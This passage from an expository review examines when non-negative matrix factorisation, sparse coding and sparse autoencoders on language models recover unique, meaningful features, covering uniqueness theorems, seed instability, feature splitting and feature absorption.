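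Neither theorem covers the swimmer images, because both require the data to span as many dimensions as there are units. *Robust Near-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Using Linear Optimization* (2013) reports that the 256 images span only 13 dimensions, although an exact non-negative code needs 16 units. The images span fewer dimensions because each limb can be in only one position at a time. If two swimmers exchange left arms, the sum of their images stays the same, so any one of the four images involved is a combination of the other three, with one subtraction, which a non-negative code doesn't allow. One standard algorithm, which extracts parts one at a time until nothing remains, stops after 13 and fails. The torso is another obstacle because it appears in every image.

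Even where a theorem applies, the minimum-volume rule is a choice. Qi and colleagues use a table of men and women in five groups, according to how people rate their own health. Men make up 54.8% of the "very good" group and 37.9% of the "very bad" group, with the other groups in between. If two reference vectors have to account for all five groups, the minimum-volume rule makes them as similar as possible, so they are the "very good" and "very bad" groups themselves. A rule that makes them as different as possible gives one vector that is all men and another that is all women. Each answer is unique under its rule, and geologists use both rules to infer the sources of mixed sediments. The minimum-volume answer matches the true sources only if those sources are as close together as the data permit.

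Lee and Seung suggested adding layers for harder images, but this brings back some of the ambiguity. *Supervised Deep Multimodal Matrix Factorization for Interpretable Brain Network Analysis* (2026) replaces a single non-negative factor with a product of several. Separability can make the product unique, but the individual layers remain ambiguous.

### Whole faces and explicit sparseness

In 2001 Li and colleagues applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the ORL face photographs and obtained patterns that covered the whole face. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, repeated both this experiment and Lee and Seung's on the CBCL images, and again obtained whole faces from ORL and parts from CBCL.

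Li and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to alignment. A reference vector always covers the same pixels, so it can't represent a nose that moves from photograph to photograph. According to Spratling, the two experiments also used different objectives, the divergence for CBCL and the squared error for ORL. The change of objective is a less likely cause, because Lee and Seung obtained similar parts from their own images with the squared error.

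Hoyer's remedy was to control sparseness directly. For a vector v with n entries, Hoyer defines

sparseness(v) = (√n − Σ|vⱼ|/√Σvⱼ²)/(√n − 1).

Sparseness is 1 if only one entry is nonzero and 0 if all entries are equal. The vector (1,1,0,0) scores 0.59. The user can fix the sparseness of the reference vectors, so that each has few bright pixels, or of the activities, so that each unit is active in few images, or of both. After each gradient step, the program replaces every constrained vector with the nearest non-negative vector with the required sparseness.

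| Faces | Required sparseness | Reference vectors after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBCL | None | Local features |
| CBCL | 0.8 for reference vectors | Local features |
| CBCL | 0.2 for reference vectors | Whole-face patterns |
| CBCL | 0.8 for activities | Whole faces, as in vector quantisation |
| ORL | None | Whole-face patterns |
| ORL | 0.5, 0.6 or 0.75 for reference vectors | More local as the value rises |

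Sparse activities produce whole faces because each image can use only a few units, and each must therefore supply more of the image. Hoyer says that the application determines which factor to constrain. A doctor might assume that each disease is rare but causes many symptoms, and so make the activities sparse and leave the reference vectors unrestricted. On patches of natural scenes, plain factorisation gave round blobs, while a sparseness of 0.85 for the activities gave oriented edges and lines.

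Hoyer's results show that the method can produce parts from the ORL faces, but they are weak evidence that those faces consist of such parts, because requiring reference vectors to have few bright pixels will produce small patches from almost any images.

Spratling tested these methods on the bars, where the right answer is known. The plain versions, constrained only to be non-negative, missed many bars in the standard test. They generally found the bars when Spratling changed the images so that bars added where they crossed, as the model assumes. Methods with Hoyer's constraint on the reference vectors largely avoided missing bars even in the original images. With 32 units and only 100 training images, this constraint led to an average of 15.7 of the 16 bars being found, and all 16 when Spratling constrained the activities as well.

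Spratling then varied the width and frequency of the bars. Each 16 × 16 image could contain seven thin bars and one bar nine pixels wide in each direction, and vertical bars appeared a quarter as often as horizontal ones. By Hoyer's formula, a thin bar has a sparseness of 0.8 and a wide one 0.27, so no single required sparseness suits both. Of the factorisation methods, only non-negative sparse coding ever found all 16 bars, and it did so in one trial out of 25.

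Spratling's own neural network, in which active units block one another's inputs, found them all in 18 of the 25 trials. The same network learned whole faces when it was trained on the CBCL faces.

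## Sparse coding and the proofs that its parts are unique

Sparse coding allows negative numbers and relies instead on a preference for few active units. Olshausen and Field trained such a code on photographs of natural scenes in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), and most of its reference vectors became short edges. Mathematicians have since worked out when sparsity leaves only one possible set of parts.

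### A price on activity

For each input x, the code minimises

‖x − Σ aᵢwᵢ‖² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ),

where S is a cost that is lowest at zero, λ sets the price of activity relative to error, and σ is a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried |a|, log(1 + a²) and −exp(−a²) for S, with similar results. All three charge less when a few units do most of the work. Under |a|, the activities 1 and 0 cost 1, while 0.71 and 0.71, which have the same sum of squares, cost 1.41.

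Training alternates between two steps. First, the program holds the reference vectors fixed and searches for the activities that minimise the objective function for each image. A unit's activity rises if its vector matches the image and falls if other active units account for the same pixels, while S always pulls it towards zero. Then the program holds the activities fixed and moves each reference vector in the direction of aᵢ(x − x̂), averaged over many images. The program must also control the vectors' lengths. Otherwise it could double every vector and halve every activity, which would lower the objective function without changing the reconstruction.

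Olshausen and Field first trained their method on artificial images made from known parts: single pixels, gratings, or overlapping patches of stripes. In each case the learned vectors matched the parts. They then trained 192 units on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs, updating the vectors about 4,000 times. Unlike the principal components of similar patches, which are not localised, almost all the vectors covered a small area. They also had a definite orientation and scale, and so were much like the patterns that excite simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals.

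As with the faces, there are no known parts to check this second result against. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, point out that many algorithms find similar edges in many sets of images. This is some evidence that the parts are unique, but weaker evidence that they correspond to real parts of the images, since the algorithms could share a wrong assumption about how images are made.

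The 192 units were fewer than the 256 pixels, but the method also allows more units than input dimensions, and the reference vectors may overlap. Olshausen and Field (1997) examine this case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. Each input then has infinitely many exact codes, and the penalty on activity determines which one is used. For example, if the reference vectors are (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6,0.8), the third unit can reproduce the input (0.6,0.8) alone with activity 1. The first two can reproduce it together with activities 0.6 and 0.8, which total 1.4. With a penalty of |a| per unit, the code uses only the third unit, even though the other two vectors also overlap the input.

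If the input had come from the first two parts, this answer would be wrong. Sparsity can recover the true activities only when no other code for the input is as sparse.

### When the reference vectors are known

If we know the reference vectors and want the activities, the relevant property is the *spark*, the smallest number of reference vectors that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them with nonzero weights gives zero. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) gives a short proof that a code with fewer than spark/2 active units is sparser than every other code for the same input. The difference between two codes for the same input reproduces zero, so it must involve at least as many units as the spark. Two codes that each have fewer than spark/2 active units have too few between them, so they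 can't both reproduce the input.

Computing the spark is NP-hard, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes, which in practice rules it out for large codes. The *mutual coherence* μ is much easier to compute. Scale every reference vector to length 1, take the dot product of each pair, and μ is the largest absolute value. The input then determines its activities uniquely if the number of active units k satisfies

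k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

For μ = 0.1 the right-hand side is 5.5, so up to five units may be active. In the example with (0.6, 0.8), μ is 0.8, so only one unit may be active.

Suppose a weighted sum of p unit-length vectors is zero, and let c be the absolute value of the weight that is largest in absolute value. In the dot product of the sum with that weight's vector, the vector itself contributes c in absolute value, and the other p − 1 contribute at most μc each. They can cancel it only if (p − 1)μ ≥ 1, so the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. The bound is half of this.

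Searching every set of units for the unique code takes far too long, but Bruckstein and colleagues show that two practical methods find it under the same bound. One minimises the total absolute activity, Σ|aᵢ|, among codes that reproduce the input exactly. The other, a greedy method, picks the vector that best matches the input, refits the activities of all the units picked so far, subtracts their combined contribution from the input, and repeats on the remainder.

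The greedy method works because a true part always matches best. Suppose μ = 0.1, five units are active, and the largest contribution has length 1. The dot product of that contribution's unit-length vector with the input is at least 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6 in absolute value, while the dot product for an inactive unit is at most 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. With six active units, these limits become 0.5 and 0.6, so the method might pick a wrong unit, though it often won't.

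The coherence bound is conservative. In 256 dimensions, any 512 vectors have a coherence of at least 0.044, so the bound never guarantees a unique answer for more than 11 active units. Random vectors almost certainly have a spark of 257, which guarantees a unique answer for up to 128. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, find a similar gap between the worst case and the typical one. They study units that are either on or off, and read them with one round of dot products and a threshold. In d dimensions, with n well-spread vectors, this method identifies every set of active units up to a size of order √d, and almost all random sets up to order d/log n.

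Requiring activities to be non-negative can also allow more units to be active without losing uniqueness. Three vectors at 120 degrees in a plane have μ = ½, so the bound guarantees uniqueness for only one active unit. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that the code is still unique with two active units if activities cannot be negative. With all three active, uniqueness fails because equal activities cancel.

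### When the reference vectors are unknown

Someone looking for constituents usually has to learn the reference vectors as well. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved that sparse data can determine them, up to order and scale. Their theorem compares the true code with any rival that has the same number of units, M, and also reproduces every input exactly. It places these conditions on both codes:

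- Any 2k reference vectors are linearly independent.
- Every input has exactly k active units.
- Every possible set of k units is the active set for at least k + 1 inputs.
- Any k + 1 lists of activities with the same active units span k dimensions, and any k + 1 with different active units span k + 1.

The conditions on the rival code are hard to check, because a user who has found one code can't inspect all the others. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, remove almost all of these conditions. The true vectors must still satisfy the independence condition, but a rival only has to have M units and use at most k of them for each input. With enough suitably varied inputs, every such rival has the true reference vectors and the true activities, up to order and scale.

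The argument is easiest to follow for k = 1. Every input is a multiple of one of the M true vectors, so the data lie on M separate lines through zero. A rival code with only M vectors, limited to one unit per input, must have exactly one vector on each line.

For k = 2, inputs with the same two active units lie in the plane that those units' vectors span. Suppose there are 16 units, which gives 120 possible pairs, and each true plane contains 240 inputs, no two in the same direction. A rival also has 120 pairs, so at least two inputs in each true plane must use the same rival pair. Two inputs in different directions determine a plane, so the rival pair spans that same plane.

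Every true plane is therefore also a rival plane. The true plane for units 1 and 2 meets the one for units 1 and 3 only along the line through the first reference vector. Hillar and Sommer show that the two matching rival pairs must share a unit, so the shared unit's vector must lie on this line. Repeating the argument identifies every vector. For larger k, the planes become k-dimensional spaces and the proof takes more steps.

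Sparse coding does not require each part to appear alone, as separability does, and it allows negative activities. Mixing the reference vectors leaves the product of an unconstrained factorisation unchanged, but sparse coding rules this out because some inputs would then need more than the k active units allowed.

This construction needs a lot of data. It uses 28,800 inputs for 16 units with two active, and it works for every set of true vectors that meets the independence condition. If the activities are random and the true vectors are fixed in advance, three inputs per pair of units, or 360 in total, are enough with probability one. But the number of possible sets of active units grows very quickly, and with 512 units and five active, six inputs per set would come to about 1.7 trillion. Hillar and Sommer say that experiments suggest much less data is enough in practice.

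They also describe a correct code whose reference vectors looked like noise. Researchers had compressed patches of natural images to half their size with a random matrix before training. Correlating the activities with the original patches recovered the familiar edges. Judging a code by whether its vectors look like parts, as people did with the faces, can therefore lead someone to reject a correct code or accept an incorrect one.

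### Noise, missing combinations and spare units

Real data are noisy and rarely contain every combination of parts. Even when the vectors are known, sparse codes are in general unstable under noise. However, Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) prove in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* that they are stable if the code is sparse enough and the vectors have a favourable structure. For unknown vectors, Garfinkle and Hillar prove that if another sparse code reproduces every noiseless input to within a small enough error ε, its vectors are within a constant times ε of the true ones, after reordering and rescaling.

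They also show that a few combinations can be enough if, for each unit, the combinations containing it have no other unit in common. For example, 16 units could be arranged in a 4 × 4 grid, with the active units always forming one complete row or column. Each unit is the only one shared by its row and its column, so these eight of the 1,820 possible sets of four meet the condition. Each combination still needs thousands of inputs with varied activities.

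The condition fails when two constituents always occur together. If their activities vary separately, the inputs determine the plane that contains both vectors but not the vectors themselves. If they keep a fixed ratio, a single unit can replace both. The parts can also be ambiguous when only one depends on the other, as with the inputs (3,1) and (0,1) at the start, where the first part never appeared without the second.

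An incorrect value of k causes a different failure. Suppose each input contains only one of three orthogonal parts, e₁, e₂ and e₃, but the user allows two active units. The vectors e₁ + e₂, e₁ − e₂ and e₃ then reconstruct the inputs as well as the true ones do. Minimising the total number of active units over the data set excludes this alternative. Garfinkle and Hillar extend their theorem to that objective, though the extension requires more data.

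Spare units weaken the guarantee gradually. In the grid example, a code with 17 units must contain at least 15 of the 16 true vectors, up to a small error, and a code with 20 must contain at least 12. The theorem doesn't identify them.

The uniqueness proofs don't ensure that training finds the right code. Hillar and Sommer leave that question open, because the usual algorithms, like those for non-negative matrix factorisation, can stop at a poor solution. Their theorem applies once an algorithm has reproduced the data with k active units per input. Olshausen and Field's code for photographs left an error of 10% of the image variance, so the exact theorem doesn't apply to it.

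### What an optimal code looks like when the data are not sparse sums

The theorems above start from data that really are sparse sums. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, makes no assumption about where the data came from and derives conditions that every optimal code must meet. The objective is to minimise the average of

‖x − b − Σ aᵢwᵢ‖² + 2λ Σ aᵢ,

with non-negative activities, reference vectors of length 1 and a constant vector b that the code adds to every reconstruction. The conditions hold for any solution that small changes cannot improve.

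One of them links the angle between two reference vectors to the times when their units are silent. Let θ be the angle between the vectors of units 1 and 2. While unit 1 is silent, record the lowest and highest activity of unit 2, and divide both by unit 2's average over all the data. The value of 1 − cos θ must lie between these two numbers. If unit 2 never falls below half its average while unit 1 is silent, for example, the vectors must be at least 60 degrees apart. (The full condition considers all the other units at once and is stricter.)

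Independent sparse parts pass easily, because each takes its full range of values while the other is absent. Mutually exclusive categories also pass if each is absent from at least half of the inputs. But a hierarchy fails. If a "labrador" unit is active only when a "dog" unit is, it is always zero while the dog unit is inactive. The condition could then hold only if 1 − cos θ were zero, which would make the two vectors identical.

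For example, suppose most inputs are (0,0), labradors are (1,1) and all other dogs are (1,0). The natural code has a dog vector (1,0) and a labrador vector (0,1), so reproducing a labrador takes a total activity of 2. If the second vector instead points along (1,1), it reproduces labradors with an activity of only 1.41 and leaves the dog unit inactive. The dog unit is then active for every dog except labradors, a fault known as feature absorption. Both codes reproduce the inputs exactly, but the second scores better on the objective because it uses less activity. It does so even though it no longer shows that labradors are a kind of dog.

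The parts a code leaves out can also distort the parts it keeps. Dorrell shows that if a code has a dog unit but no labrador unit, the optimal dog vector must include some of the labrador direction. But a missing part that varies widely while each unit is inactive can stay in the reconstruction error without affecting the vectors.

A constituent that is present most of the time causes another mismatch. When the data vary along a single line and λ is close to zero, the optimal code needs one unit if the constituent's quantity is at its minimum in more than half of the inputs. Otherwise it needs two units for the same constituent, with opposite vectors, one for values above the median and one for values below.

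Adding units eventually produces a joint code even when the data are sums of independent parts. Suppose (1,0) and (0,1) are each present or absent independently, and both are rare. With two units, the input (1,1) requires a total activity of 2. A third unit along the diagonal lowers this to 1.41 because, as in the labrador example, the straight line to a point is never longer than a route through several vectors. With unlimited units, there is an optimal code that gives each direction in the data, measured from b, its own unit. This agrees with Luttrell's finding that a larger code book eventually favours a joint code. The uniqueness theorems avoid the problem by fixing the number of units or limiting how many are spare.

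Dorrell tested the conditions on a sparse autoencoder trained on internal signals of the language model GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search for activities with one fast calculation. Among 3,700 sufficiently active units, no pair violated the rule about angles. Violations appeared when the same code processed signals from other layers of the model, or French and German text. Testing the conditions can therefore reveal that a code no longer suits its data. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum. They also can't show that the units are constituents, because exclusive categories satisfy them as easily as independent parts do.

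### Recovery when constituents almost never coincide

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) return to data with known constituents and study what the fast calculation recovers. Their encoder takes the dot product of the input with each reference vector and sets negative results to zero. It has no constant term, and its training objective has no penalty on activity. The constituents are independent and equally likely to be present, and there are more of them than input dimensions. No two of their directions have a positive dot product.

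If the code has at least as many units as there are constituents, the true reference vectors become optimal as the probability that any given constituent is absent approaches 1. The encoder then also returns the true activities. Cui and colleagues conclude that this optimum is unique up to order if the number of units equals the number of constituents.

The uniqueness claim needs an exception. If the four true vectors are (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), rotating them all by 45 degrees gives another code that reproduces every input exactly, with two active units where the true code has one. A penalty on activity, or a limit of one active unit, would exclude the rotated code.

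These assumptions are demanding. Extreme sparsity means that inputs with two constituents are negligibly rare, so nearly every non-empty input contains only one. At most 2d nonzero vectors in d dimensions can have no positive dot products with one another, so the assumptions exclude any network that stores more than twice as many concepts as it has dimensions.

Cui and colleagues also show that at lower sparsity the encoder can fail to recover the constituents' activities, even with the true reference vectors. When three constituents have directions 120 degrees apart and activities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

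Two separate errors contribute to this. First, equal activities of all three cancel in the sum, so no method could distinguish this input from one with activities 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Second, even if the true activities were 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the one-step encoder would return 0.3, 0 and 0, whereas a search for the smallest total activity that reproduces the input would find the true values exactly. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes more generally that a nearly linear encoder is probably not expressive enough to find the solutions that the uniqueness theorems describe.

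## Sparse autoencoders on language models

A sparse autoencoder is a sparse code for the signals inside a neural network. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a vector for every token. Researchers collect millions of these vectors, known as *activations*, and train the autoencoder to rebuild each one as a sum of a few reference vectors. The language model itself stays as it was. (Steerling-8B, the subject of the next section, has a sum of concept vectors built into the model.)

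### Decomposing an activation

A sparse autoencoder computes its activities in one step, without a search. For an activation x,

a = σ(Ex + c)

x̂ = a₁w₁ + … + a_M w_M + b.

E is a matrix of encoder weights, b and c are constant vectors, and σ sets most of the activities to zero. In the original version, σ replaces negative numbers with zero (a function called ReLU), and training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣaᵢ. In the TopK version, σ keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, so training doesn't need the penalty λΣaᵢ. As in sparse coding, the reference vectors need a fixed length, usually 1.

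Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. The autoencoders had between 768 and 98,304 units, of which 35 to 44 were active on average. The squared error fell from 2.72 for the smallest to 1.14 for the largest. As in any additive code, each active unit contributes an identifiable part of the reconstruction. The reconstruction also includes a constant vector b, which belongs to no unit.

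The parts, however, are parts of an activation rather than of the text. One could plot Luttrell's reference vectors like inputs and see a hump, but a list of 768 numbers from the middle of GPT-2 has no recognizable shape. Researchers therefore collect the texts that activate a unit most strongly and look for what they have in common. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the interpretation is then determined by a set of examples rather than by the vector. Often a language model writes the description, and researchers score it by how well it predicts which other texts activate the unit.

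Correspondence now involves two claims, that the reference vector matches something the network actually builds its activations from, and that the description matches what that thing represents. A good description of when a unit is active supports the second claim but does little to support the first.

### Why the superposition hypothesis motivates the method

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, which makes it hard to understand a network by studying its neurons individually. One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features must share neurons.

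Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. Their network compresses a list of feature values f into a shorter vector h = Wf and is trained to reconstruct f as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each feature is zero with a set probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. With 20 features, five dimensions and no sparsity, the network stored the five most important features along perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them along overlapping directions, beginning with pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

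A network can represent two features with one number by giving them opposite signs, h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, as long as only one feature is active. If both are active, with values 0.7 and 0.5, h is 0.2 and the ReLUs output 0.2 and 0. But if each feature is active independently in 1% of inputs, both are active in only one input in 10,000. Shi and colleagues note that any linear decoder for two features in one dimension leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained. In larger spaces, the network can use many directions that are nearly at right angles, and a negative bias b removes the small interference between them.

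If a language model works like this, its activations are sparse sums of more vectors than there are dimensions. The uniqueness theorems for sparse coding concern such data, and an autoencoder with many more units than dimensions might then find the network's features. But Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise from features at right angles to one another, if the features' directions do not line up with the neurons. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from their small networks to real ones.

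In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and, separately, Cunningham and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on small language models and found many units with one recognisable meaning. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to GPT-4. Leask and colleagues describe an early warning sign from the 2023 work. A unit for base64, a way of writing data as text, was replaced in a larger code by three units, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. This is called *feature splitting*. Larger codes also contained units with no counterpart in smaller ones, such as units for individual chemical elements.

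Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model so that they could verify claims such as "this model will never lie". Paulo and Belrose (2025) observe in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that this seems to presuppose a unique, objective decomposition. They tested whether training a sparse autoencoder finds one.

### Different seeds, different units

Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the units of two codes to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors after each is scaled to length 1. A unit counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by reference vectors gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

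In a code with 32,768 units on Pythia-160M, a small language model, 42% of units were shared across training seeds. In a code with 131,072 units on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. These percentages are low for a lenient test, which counts two units as the same at a similarity of 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a code's units still appeared in no other code.

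Many of the unshared units were easy to interpret, so each run misses patterns that another run finds. One such unit responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1, but its similarity to its matched unit in the other code was only 0.10.

Overlap fell when the codes had more units or more active units, and rose with longer training. Codes with the penalty λΣaᵢ were more stable than TopK codes. Earlier studies of smaller codes of this kind on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of units in common.

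*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used 96 seeds to estimate how often each unit reappears across runs. It used TopK codes on GPT-2 with 16,384 units, 64 of them active, and compared only the reference vectors. On average, a unit had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Most units reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between. The average may be higher here because the code is smaller or the test is easier, among other possible reasons.

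The unstable units were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their descriptions more often concerned spelling or punctuation. To allow for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues silenced four unstable units for every stable one. Silencing the unstable units still had much less effect on the reconstruction and on the language model's predictions.

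The unstable units' reference vectors still lay mostly in the same region in every run, and this region had fewer effective dimensions than that of the stable units. Each run seems to produce different axes within the shared region, much as a factorisation can replace two reference vectors with any other two in the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data whose true features lay in a low-dimensional region. The codes recovered the region but not the individual features. For such units, the data determine the region, and each unit's direction within it depends on the seed.

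Stable reference vectors don't guarantee stable activities either. Suppose a code has reference vectors (1,0), (0,1) and unit-length vectors along (2,1) and (1,2), and allows at most two active units. It can rebuild the input (1,1) from the first pair with activities of 1 each, or from the second pair with activities of about 0.75 each. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello use a larger version of this example to prove that two encoders with the same reference vectors can be equally accurate yet activate different units.

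In pairs of TopK codes on Pythia-160M, the matched reference vectors had an average similarity of 0.81, but the units active in both codes made up only 40% of the units active in either. With 40 active units in each code, that means about 23 in common, so two such accounts of the same token would differ in almost half of their entries.

### Different sizes, different units

Leask and colleagues compared codes of different sizes by moving units from one to another, which they call stitching. Of the 1,536 units in one GPT-2 code, 657 had no counterpart in the 768-unit code with a similarity of 0.7 or more. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding the unmatched units to the smaller code usually reduced its error, so the smaller code had been missing information. Adding the matched units usually increased the error, because they duplicated information already in the code.

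Some units in larger codes resembled several units in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues therefore trained a second sparse autoencoder on the reference vectors of a 49,152-unit code. This second autoencoder had 2,304 units, used about four for each vector and explained 55% of the variance. For example, it split the vector for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. As a check, GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a unit's parts and picked the right unit out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

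Some of this is another case of Luttrell's joint code. A larger code can use one active "blue square" unit in place of two, one for the colour and one for the shape. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single code size gives a complete list of indivisible features.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found more agreement across sizes. They trained codes with 512 to 131,072 units on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. Of the reference vectors in the 4,096-unit codes, 73% for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger codes. Comparing when units were active instead gave 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron.

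The two results conflict less than they seem to. Leask and colleagues count units in a larger code that have no counterpart in a smaller one, while Peng and colleagues count units in a smaller code that survive in larger ones. Any growing list of features would contain new units of the kind Leask and colleagues count. The two groups do disagree about units like the one for Einstein, which Peng and colleagues expect to break up into simpler units once a code is large enough and is allowed to use enough units at once.

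### How one feature absorbs another

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a fault that is hard to notice from a unit's description. For example, a unit appears to respond to every word that starts with S but doesn't activate on a few of them, for no obvious reason.

The cause is feature absorption, as in the labrador example of the previous section. Suppose s and t are perpendicular vectors of length 1, where s represents "starts with S" and t represents the word "short". The activation for "short" is s + t. Separate units for s and t must both be active to rebuild it, but a merged unit with its vector along s + t can rebuild it alone. This unit for "short" has *absorbed* the feature "starts with S", with no loss of accuracy, because "short" always starts with S.

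In the labrador example, absorption helped by lowering the penalty on activity. TopK codes have no such penalty, but absorption frees one of the k places for another unit, which can reduce the error elsewhere. The objective therefore favours a code that no longer indicates the first letter of "short". The contributions still add up correctly, because the activation contains s and the merged unit added it.

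The features don't even have to occur together every time. Suppose t appears with s in a fraction q of cases and alone in the rest, and each active unit costs λ. When t appears, the separate code pays 2λ or λ, an average of (1 + q)λ. The merged code always pays λ, but when t appears alone, the nearest multiple of s + t leaves a squared error of ½. The merged code is cheaper if

λ > (1 − q)/2q.

For q = 0.9, this requires a penalty of only 0.06 per active unit. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the same dependence on the penalty in small simulations. It also finds partial absorption when the relative strengths of the two features vary. The broader unit then sometimes responds weakly instead of staying inactive.

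Detecting absorption in a real model requires knowing where a feature is present. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes the test used in SAEBench, a standard test suite for sparse autoencoders. Researchers train a linear classifier, or *probe*, on labelled words to find the direction for a first letter. They then look for words that the probe classifies correctly although the letter's main units are inactive. Such a word counts as absorption if another active unit has a reference vector close to the probe's direction and contributes enough along it. Chanin and colleagues tested codes for Google's Gemma 2 models and found absorption more common in codes with more units and in codes with fewer active units.

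Features can also merge in the other direction. Suppose k related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, are active together, and each has a vector made of a shared "fruit" part and a part of its own with length α, at right angles to everything else. Separate units rebuild the sum exactly at a cost of λk. A single fruit unit costs λ and leaves a squared error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1).

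*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives this boundary. In all 30 settings of a synthetic test, the change from separate units to a shared one occurred within 15% of the derived boundary. With α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 for two concepts and 0.375 for three, so larger groups merge at a lower value.

### The wrong number of active units

The user has to choose k, or a penalty that leads to some average number of active units, without knowing how many features the activations contain. Shi and colleagues cite work by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showing that allowing too few or too many active units distorts the reference vectors. With too few, the code mixes features that tend to occur together. With too many, it can use other arbitrary mixtures, like the pair e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂ in the previous section.

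A small example shows how too low a limit on active units can favor the wrong vectors. Let a and b be two features at right angles, each of strength 1. Both are present in half of the inputs, a alone in a quarter and b alone in a quarter. With k = 1, a code whose two units match the features misses one feature whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.5. A code with one unit along a and another along a + b reconstructs every input exactly except b alone, where its squared error is 0.5. Its average is therefore 0.125, a quarter of the matching code's. With k = 2, the matching code has no error, while the other still can't reconstruct b alone exactly without a negative activity.

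Peng and colleagues saw such an effect with words that begin with the letter "a". In their 512-unit code for Gemini, one unit was active for 88 to 100% of the words beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" or "as". In the 2,048-unit code, the corresponding unit was active for only 24% of the "ab" words, 34% of the "ap" words and 39% of the "as" words, because units specific to those two-letter beginnings were active instead. The reference vectors of these specific units contained some of the general "a" direction, as expected from absorption. At 131,072 units, the general unit was active for 93 to 100% of the words in each group, and the code also contained the specific units.

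The smaller codes allowed at most 32 active units, and the largest allowed 128. When Peng and colleagues raised the limit to 128 for every code, the dip disappeared. The splitting therefore came mainly from the limit on active units, and adding more units while keeping the limit at 32 might not have fixed it.

### Tests with known answers, and random baselines

No one has a list of a language model's features, so the clearest tests of correspondence use simulations. Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of latent representations?*, simulated the activity of 20,000 genes controlled by 100 regulators. The simulation gave the regulators random values, then added noise and switched some regulators off depending on the type of cell. The resulting values directly affected the genes. Schuster trained an ordinary autoencoder on the genes and a sparse one on the first one's internal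 vectors. The best sparse units matched the regulators' final values almost perfectly, but no single unit represented the original random values, which the noise and switching had partly hidden.

When a network is trained on a board game, researchers can partly check its sparse codes against the known state of the board. Shi and colleagues report tests on a model that had learned to predict chess moves from written games. Its best sparse codes scored 0.48 out of 1 for matching individual facts about the board and 0.85 for reconstructing the board. Codes trained on a network with random weights scored 0.11 and 0.01, so most of the result came from what the network had learned. But linear probes scored 0.98 on both tests, so the codes had missed or split up information that was present in the network.

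Even a matching reference vector is not enough if its unit is inactive when the feature is present. In another simulation that Shi and colleagues describe, 22 features each had a reference vector with a similarity above 0.9. In a well-trained code, two of the matching units were never active when their feature was present, compared with up to 17 in a deliberately degraded code.

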